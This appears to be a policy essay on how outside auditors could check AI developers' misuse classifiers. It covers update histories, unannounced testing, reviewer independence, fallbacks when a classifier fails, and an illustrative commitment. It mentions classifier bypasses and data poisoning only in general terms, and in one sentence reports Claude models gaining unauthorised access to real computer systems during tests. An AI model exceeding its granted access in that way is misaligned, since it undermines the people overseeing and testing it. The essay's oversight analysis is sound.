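An auditor first needs a complete version history that shows when each classifier went live, on which services, with what cutoff, and to guard which model. The auditor can then match every published test result to the version that produced it and see how long that version stayed in use. The list of services should come from billing or computing records, not from the safeguards team.

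The auditor should also trace a random sample of training examples back to the attacks and people they came from. If the records don't allow this, the developer probably couldn't remove a malicious participant's contributions either.

The developer should give the auditor test results for each version of the classifier, including every attack that an older version blocked and a newer one let through. The auditor also needs the results for updates the developer rejected, because a pass can be weaker evidence when it follows a series of failures. Suppose a flawed classifier has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer trains up to ten flawed candidates and releases the first one that passes, there is about a 40% chance that a flawed classifier will be released. With the rejected results, the auditor could see how many failures came before the published pass.

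An auditor can use incident logs to see how long each bypass worked, when the developer learned of it, and when the repair reached every service, but can't rely on logs alone. The setting that turned off the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms also turned off the logging, so the incident log would have been empty.

One reason an auditor needs the right to test without notice is that a developer that knows when a test will take place can tighten the classifier's cutoff that week or delay a risky update, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. The auditor should use accounts that the safeguards team can't recognise, on services the auditor chooses. A few people elsewhere in the company would need to know about the test, so that the developer doesn't mistake the auditor for a terrorist and report it to the police.

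### Why a yearly audit misses a weekly update

Suppose a developer updates its classifier every week, and one update opens a serious gap that stays open for six weeks (these figures are invented). An auditor who tests the live system once, at a random time during the year, has a 12% chance of testing while the gap is open. Four tests at random times raise the chance to 39%, and twelve raise it to 77%. The chances of finding the gap would be lower, because an auditor can miss a gap that is open.

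Even if the yearly test finds no problems, it directly covers only one of the year's 52 classifiers. The result supports claims about the other 51 only if the developer made them the same way and tested them as carefully. The auditor can check this by examining the update process.

Suppose five of the 52 updates skipped a required test. An auditor who read the records of ten randomly chosen updates would have a 67% chance of finding at least one of the five, and reading 20 would raise this to 92%. But test results are computer files, so software could check the records of all 52, leaving the auditor free to investigate the suspicious ones.

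A workable schedule would combine these checks.

| When | What the auditor does | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Uses software to check that the tests and approvals are complete | Skipped tests, missing approvals, changes made after testing |
| Every month, without notice | Attacks the live system on several services | New gaps, and services where the classifier isn't running |
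| Every three months | Traces training examples and reads the records of rejected updates | Poisoned sources, and repeated attempts to pass a test |
| Every year | Reviews the update rules and the safety case | Tests that are too easy, and outdated assumptions about attackers |

The yearly review is still necessary because a developer could follow a bad rule perfectly. If the tests contained only old attacks, all 52 records might be complete while every version had the same weakness.

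Anthropic promises that roughly once a year a third party will review whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". The policy has no rules for testing and approving individual classifier updates, so a reviewer could find full compliance without looking at any update. If Anthropic added such rules to the policy, the promised review would cover them.

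### Who chooses the auditor, who pays and who edits

Anthropic's policy has sensible rules for choosing reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. A reviewer's revenue, reputation and success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with it. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

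Refusing payment removes only some of the developer's influence over an evaluator. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, using Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access and would have much less to publish without it. A contract that guaranteed several years of access, whatever the evaluator found, would probably protect its independence better than refusing payment does.

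METR's terms changed considerably during 2026, as the table shows. The October entry is Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the misalignment section. They agreed their terms before Anthropic announced wider access. The last entry is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published alongside its November review.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
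|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report | Some non-public evidence and written answers | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, an interview and the model itself | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the August report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

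METR saw far more in November than in the spring, but it could publish less of what mattered. It could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much of the case they can't check, which is better than a summary that doesn't mention the omissions, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden part.

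Under Anthropic's policy, a full external review must include an opinion on whether the redactions are justified and whether they affect any disagreement. Anthropic promises not to restrict what these reviewers publish, apart from confidential information. It held a veto over two of METR's reviews, which was inconsistent with that aim, although Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and never used the veto. METR wants such veto rights limited to redactions. Even an unused veto can do damage, because the reviewer knows about it while writing.

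Access is also of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but her point is good. Running the same test on every version is the easiest way to see whether a classifier has become worse, as long as the auditor also tries new attacks.

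### The Trust's power to demand a review

Since April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to require an external review of any Risk Report, or of particular sections. It could therefore request a review of only the biological-weapons section and refuse to approve reviewers who don't understand classifiers. The review can be public or private.

The Trust had not used this power when Anthropic published its August report. The Next Web listed an outside audit first among the things that would settle doubts about the report, and Zvi thought the Trust should request one next time at the latest. The report had just revealed the eleven-month gap on the contractors' platforms, which seems like a very good reason to request an audit.

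The trustees are well placed to ask for a review because, according to Anthropic (2026), they are independent of the company's management and investors. They don't need to be experts on classifiers, since the outside reviewers would do the technical work. The Trust also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and the company plans to publish such a report every year. The Trust could say there whether it had requested a review and, if not, why.

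Without a request from the Trust, Anthropic has to arrange a full external review only if the Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions for themselves. Dangerous biological knowledge doesn't count toward that threshold. A model could therefore be capable of giving terrorists substantial help, with only its classifier preventing this, and still not trigger a mandatory review.

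Anthropic's November announcement about automated research may change this. Once the requirement applies, at least one outsider must see every section of the report, including those on biological weapons. But Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, so it could argue that its next report doesn't yet cover a qualifying model. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review anyway.

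### What the law and new proposals add

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can examine a model without the provider's invitation. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's programming interface or other technical means. It can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

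These powers could overcome two weaknesses of voluntary audits, because the developer can't choose the inspector or end the inspection when it goes badly. The Commission could also ask for rejected updates and repair times, since providers of the most capable models must mitigate systemic risks and a classifier is one of their main ways of doing so.

But the Act doesn't schedule regular inspections of classifiers. An evaluation that takes months would assess a classifier that the developer had since updated many times. The Commission would learn more by demanding the complete update history than by testing the current classifier. It could also require the developer to keep that history, as part of an order to reduce a risk.

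Proposals in the United States have moved toward making outside evaluation a standard requirement. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 asks governments to require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose results, risks and incidents "on an ongoing basis". For a classifier that keeps changing, ongoing disclosure is much more useful than a single report at release. Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators".

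Because the pledge says "or," a company could keep it by having outsiders measure what its model can do, without letting anyone see how it retrains its classifier. A stronger proposal would specify which records auditors can demand and how soon after an update. It would also prevent developers from picking only auditors they expect to be lenient.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers have a serious reason to keep parts of an audit secret. The government testers found classifier scores and design documents useful, and attackers would too. A list of unrepaired bypasses would help attackers even more.

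This is a strong argument against publishing such details, but a much weaker one against showing them to an auditor. Anthropic's policy already requires it to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. A team of six auditors would add at most 3%. An auditor could leak or lose something, but that risk is small compared with the risk that an undetected gap stays open for months.

Auditors' own systems also need protection. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in outside organisations' environments, Anthropic asked everyone testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Auditors could avoid this problem for much of their work by using the developer's computers, as METR's team does, and they can check records without running an unguarded model.

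The public can also learn a good deal without getting much that an attacker could use. A developer could publish how many updates it released, how many skipped a test, what share of traffic the classifier covered, and how long past repairs took. Repair times would give attackers a rough idea of how long a new bypass might last. But someone with a bypass can already find that out by trying it each day, and the developer could delay publication by a few months.

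Much of what developers withhold would mainly help their competitors. Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason to withhold details about how to speed up AI research, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold a classifier's safety record, which contains little about how to build a better model.

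Anthropic's own review process found an example of excessive secrecy. Before publishing the August report, the company gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment left anything out. According to The Next Web, the model objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair but published the report without that description. A Claude model is hardly an independent auditor of Anthropic's work, but an outside auditor could likewise ask for a general description of each hidden failure and a reason for withholding the rest.

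## Writing a commitment that says what happens when the classifier fails

A developer that hasn't said in advance what it will do when an auditor or attacker finds a serious gap in its classifier will have to decide while under pressure to keep selling the model. People disagree about whether a safety commitment should rest on a classifier at all, largely because they disagree about whether the developer can repair a bypass before someone uses it to cause serious harm.

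### Whether fast repair justifies relying on a classifier

Anthropic is the clearest defender of classifiers. Its current policy includes them in the plan for known weapons, alongside bug bounties and threat intelligence, and the company promises to keep its measures "equally or more robust" over time. Amodei argues more generally that developers can't eliminate the risks of AI but can make them "very small" with the right choices.

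The best argument for this view is that every safeguard on a public service will sometimes fail, so what matters is how long each failure lasts. Peng and colleagues showed that a developer can retrain on a single example and block most similar attacks, which lets doctors, programmers and other legitimate users keep using the model. Attackers would still have influence if developers refused to learn from them, since they could keep using any bypass they found. Even Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that for today's systems safeguards "do solve most of the problems", apart from economic and social effects.

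The opposing view is that a promise about catastrophe should not depend on something attackers can influence. Fixing the classifier cannot recall a pathogen that someone has already released. An attacker may need the classifier to fail only once, and can help cause that failure by submitting misleading examples.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* supports part of this view: it accepted that Anthropic had good reason to release Fable 5 cautiously, but pointed out that people can jailbreak the guardrails on any public model. *AI #173* went further in June 2026 and argued that nobody can draw a fine line between offensive and defensive coding skill, so a developer must either allow requests that could serve either purpose or remove much of the model's ability to code. Both pieces are about one model, and neither proposes a general rule against classifiers, but their reasoning would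 support such a rule.

Fast repair protects against some threats much better than others. Anthropic expects someone building a biological weapon to need help for weeks or months, so a six-day repair would interrupt most such projects. Cyberattacks can be much faster. The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that its Mythos-class models can turn newly disclosed software vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours, and sometimes minutes, instead of weeks. An attacker could therefore have a working exploit well before a six-day repair was finished.

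The argument is also weaker for biology than Anthropic's threat model suggests. In his review of the August 2026 Risk Report, Mowshowitz pointed out that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two steps, and then a single good answer could make a large difference. Too few people have attempted such attacks for anyone to know how common that would be.

A compromise is to accept the classifier if the developer commits in advance to a specific response when it fails. In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, the developer has a month to repair its safeguards or restrict access. Amodei favours something similar in law. According to Johnson, he is open to limits on computing power but more enthusiastic about blocking the training and release of models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for building safer technology.

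This compromise seems the most defensible position. People can use the model widely while the classifier works, and nobody has to trust the classifier after it fails. But someone still has to decide whether it has failed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that disputes over whether to block a release are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

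An automatic response could also let anyone with a good enough bypass take a competitor's product offline. One company's report set off the events that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June. A developer can reduce both problems by defining failure precisely beforehand and making the response proportionate to it.

### What each fallback costs and how fast it works

The table compares five possible fallbacks. The speeds are rough estimates.

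| Fallback | Cost to legitimate users | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier classifier | Usually small, though old false positives come back | Hours to days | The earlier version may have the same gap, or lack a later repair |
| Block more strictly | Moderate overall, but heavy in fields such as biology and security | Hours for a new rule or cutoff | An attacker may be able to disguise the subject of a request |
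| Allow only vetted users | Heavy for everyone not yet vetted | Hours to close public access, days or weeks to vet new users | An attacker may have a vetted account |
| Suspend the model | Everyone loses it, including people defending against attacks | Hours | The cost makes developers reluctant to use it |
| Hold back the next model | Users keep what they have but wait for improvements | Immediate | The model already on sale stays exposed |

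Returning to an earlier classifier takes the least work, but it helps only if the latest update caused the problem. A newly discovered attack would probably work on the earlier version too.

Stricter blocking can disrupt users much less than suspension. If it interrupted an extra 5% of sessions, about the share that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted at launch, sixty days of it would disrupt as many sessions as three days of suspension. But some users would be affected far more than others. For example, restoring the biology rules that Anthropic relaxed for Fable 5 in August would make biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model nearly seven times as common. A biologist might find the model almost useless for two months while most other users noticed nothing.

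Developers should tell users when a weaker model answers their request, because a researcher who doesn't know this may trust the answer too much. Fortune (2026) reported that users objected in June when they learned that Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests, and that Anthropic then changed the practice.

Vetted access works best if the vetting happens before anything goes wrong. A hospital or power company that applies only after a failure could wait weeks for access. OpenAI and Anthropic already release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The developer should also keep the classifier on for users it admits in an emergency. Anthropic's vetted customers can often use its models without a classifier, but extending that arrangement in a hurry would create a new risk of misuse.

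Suspending a model is the surest way to stop misuse of the service, but it also stops defenders from using it. When the US government forced Fable 5 offline, the European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, which it said offered significant benefits for cyberdefence. The policy researcher Helen Toner objected that export controls kept foreign governments from using the model just when allies were supposed to be using it to defend themselves (The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026)). If attackers have good alternatives and defenders don't, suspending a model could increase the danger. A developer should therefore try to keep access open to vetted defenders.

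Holding back the next model disrupts existing users the least, so it is the easiest promise to keep. OpenAI did this in September with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described new work on monitoring, alignment and security, undertaken partly because Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Withholding a model gives the developer a commercial reason to improve its safeguards, but it doesn't protect anyone from misuse of the models already available.

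### The release pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". This is the clearest case so far of a developer holding back models because of its classifiers.

The pause covers only the "general" release of new models. Anthropic could go on selling the models it had already released, and could presumably still offer a new one to vetted organisations. Johnson's article merges the pause with a separate six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei gave no end date for the release pause.

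Amodei also didn't specify what block rate the classifiers must reach, what test they must pass or who outside Anthropic must agree that they are good enough. If Anthropic released a new model in February, outsiders couldn't tell whether the classifiers had met the standard the company had in mind in November or whether the company had lowered that standard because a competitor was catching up.

Anthropic seems to have done more than it promised. Its published plan requires classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and its newer ones have outperformed those in tests. The plan did not obviously require a pause. Anthropic deserves credit for pausing anyway, but less careful managers could have gone ahead under the same commitment.

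Critics mostly responded to Amodei's whole package of measures. Lifland called it "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". His group's model suggests that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate is little evidence about the release pause, which is meant to prevent misuse, not slow research. To slow development, Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that lack adequate safeguards. He still thinks governments should be able to block releases, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

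Mowshowitz's objection was more basic. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will lead other companies to compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz considers the standard at the top "still woefully inadequate", so other companies could match it and still take unacceptable risks.

David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already criticised Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Amodei had compared outside evaluators at Anthropic with bank regulators. Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. His point also applies to the release pause, since nobody could penalise Anthropic for ending it early.

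A developer could partly answer Karpf by writing its fallback into the framework it must follow under California's SB 53. Ignoring the fallback would then break the law. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a developer earns from a leading model, so the threat of public exposure might matter more.

### Marginal risk, absolute risk and downloadable models

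A classifier or a release pause at one company doesn't stop attackers from using another company's model. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report therefore estimates two kinds of risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices.

Marginal risk and total risk can differ greatly. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models with weak safeguards that together create a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year (all figures here are invented). If one company withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to another, and the chance might fall only to 1.9%. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. These five figures add up to 0.5 points, although the total risk is 2%.

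Models that anyone can download strengthen the argument from marginal risk. Their developers can't force people to run a classifier on their own computers, and they can't take back copies that people have already made. If a downloadable model will soon match a guarded one, an attacker can wait and use the downloadable model instead.

How long a classifier can delay misuse depends on how long downloadable models take to match the guarded model, which may differ by field. A downloadable model could match it at coding within months and still lag well behind in biology. A developer that relies on this delay should measure the gap separately for each kind of harm.

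There is also a case where withholding a model had little apparent benefit. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and released it in November 2019 after the feared harms had not appeared. According to The Decoder, this was probably in part because alternatives were already available. But people mainly feared that GPT-2 would mass-produce misleading text, so its history is weak evidence about models that can help build weapons, where a single misuse could be catastrophic.

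Even a short delay can be valuable if people use it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up, but said "we must make wise use of the time we gain". With a six-month delay, for example, defenders could use a stronger model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar. If developers guarded every new model equally well, defenders would keep that advantage with each generation.

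The same six-month delay would probably help less in biology than in software. Many software companies can issue a fix within days or weeks, but governments could take years to expand vaccine production or make all DNA suppliers screen their orders. A classifier still prevents some attacks during the delay, but the world may not be much better prepared when it ends.

A developer's own choices can also affect how long the gap lasts. Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that other companies train models on Claude's answers, and that the resulting models may have Claude's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic may therefore help others catch up sooner by releasing a model widely.

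Once a downloadable model gives attackers equally useful help, a classifier inconveniences legitimate users for little benefit, so the low marginal risk is a good reason to loosen it. Marginal risk does not justify leaving a gap open before then. A commitment should require the developer to test whether a downloadable model is equivalent, and to publish both the absolute and the marginal risk.

### When a developer may change its own thresholds

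Any commitment depends on the developer's willingness to leave it unchanged when it becomes inconvenient. In August, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches the threshold by replacing the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. He thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others. A model that made such a team ten times faster without replacing an expert might stay below the threshold.

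The new wording is broader in one respect. In February, Anthropic described this threat as weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but the threshold now also covers events comparable to COVID-19. The change matters because above this threshold Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass reliably.

More broadly, Mowshowitz complains that he can no longer take such thresholds literally. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he expects the developer would change the threshold or otherwise get around it. He also expects a developer would act if a model were obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. The November pause fits the second prediction, since Anthropic acted without a clear written requirement.

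Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with mostly sensible release decisions so far, but he wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular result shouldn't count. People rushing to release a product are good at finding reasons that a rule doesn't apply to them. Anthropic's February rewrite gave him some grounds for concern. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

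There is a serious case for letting companies revise their commitments. Anthropic has always called its policy a "living document", and says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting a safety document in August because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's February changes, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. GovAI would rather companies were honest about their constraints than left promises in place that they won't follow, but it fears that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

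Mowshowitz accepts part of this case. He points out that developers would never write a strict rule if they could never loosen it. His disagreement with Anthropic is therefore more about how much evidence a revision should require, especially when a release is waiting on the result, than about whether to allow revision.

A rule about timing would settle much of this disagreement. A developer could tighten a threshold immediately, but a looser threshold would take effect only after a delay and would not apply to any model the developer had already tested. The developer would also publish the results under both the old and new wording. These rules would sometimes hold up a harmless model for months. But if a company never accepts such delays, outsiders have little reason to believe it would make a larger sacrifice.

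### An illustrative commitment

The following text and its numbers are examples. It applies to a public model that could significantly help people make known biological weapons. A "gap" is either a universal bypass or an outage that leaves the classifier off.

1. In any 90 days, gaps will leave the model open for no more than 9 days in total. We count each gap from the first day that, as far as we can tell, anyone could use it.
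2. We will close each gap within four days of the first credible report.
3. Our test results expire after 90 days. They expire within 14 days if we significantly change the classifier or the model, or if outside testers demonstrate a much stronger attack.
4. If we break any of these limits, we will send all biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model within 24 hours. If a gap is still open a day later, only vetted users will keep access, with the classifier on. We will not release a more capable model to the public in the meantime.
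5. We will restore normal service only after an outside tester, whom we have named in advance, attacks the repaired system and confirms in writing that it found no gap. The tester will report within ten days. The 90-day count then starts again.
6. We may tighten this commitment at any time. A change that loosens it takes effect 90 days after we publish it, and never applies to a gap that is already open.

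The nine-day limit comes from the earlier example, in which an attacker with nine days of access got only 45 of the 60 answers needed. A real developer would have to publish its own calculation, because some attackers would need fewer answers or could get them faster. The limit also applies to outages, because a classifier can fail without any attacker, as Anthropic's did for eleven months on its contractors' platforms. It applies to bypasses reported privately too, since other people may have found them.

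The nine days allow two four-day repairs but not a third, so a developer whose classifier attackers break every month would breach the commitment even if it met every repair deadline. The deadline runs from the report so that slow confirmation can't extend it. A temporary rule would meet the deadline if it closed the gap. Judging by Anthropic's repair estimates, a developer would sometimes miss the deadline, and the fallback is for those cases.

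Test results need an expiry date because both classifiers and attacks change, as the UK AI Security Institute showed in February with a stronger attack technique. The 14-day period lets a developer release an emergency repair before completing a full review.

The fallback is automatic because managers facing a failure have strong commercial reasons to wait for more evidence. It begins with biology and chemistry requests so that most users can carry on working. But the system needs a classifier to recognise those requests, and a bypass that disguises the subject might defeat that classifier too. The second step, restricting access to vetted users, doesn't depend on recognising the subject. Only universal bypasses and outages trigger the fallback, so a competitor couldn't trigger it with a narrow bypass. Holding back the next model gives the developer a financial reason to make a lasting repair.

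An outside tester confirms recovery because the people who repaired the classifier also want to relaunch the service. The tester would need enough access to attack the system properly, and even then could not prove that no gaps remained. The ten-day limit keeps users from waiting indefinitely. METR's first review of an Anthropic Risk Report took 52 days, which would be far too long for a hospital or laboratory to go without a model it relied on.

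The 90-day wait before any loosening prevents a developer from weakening the commitment to allow a launch planned for next week. A developer with good evidence for a looser rule would be delayed by three months, during which outsiders could examine that evidence.
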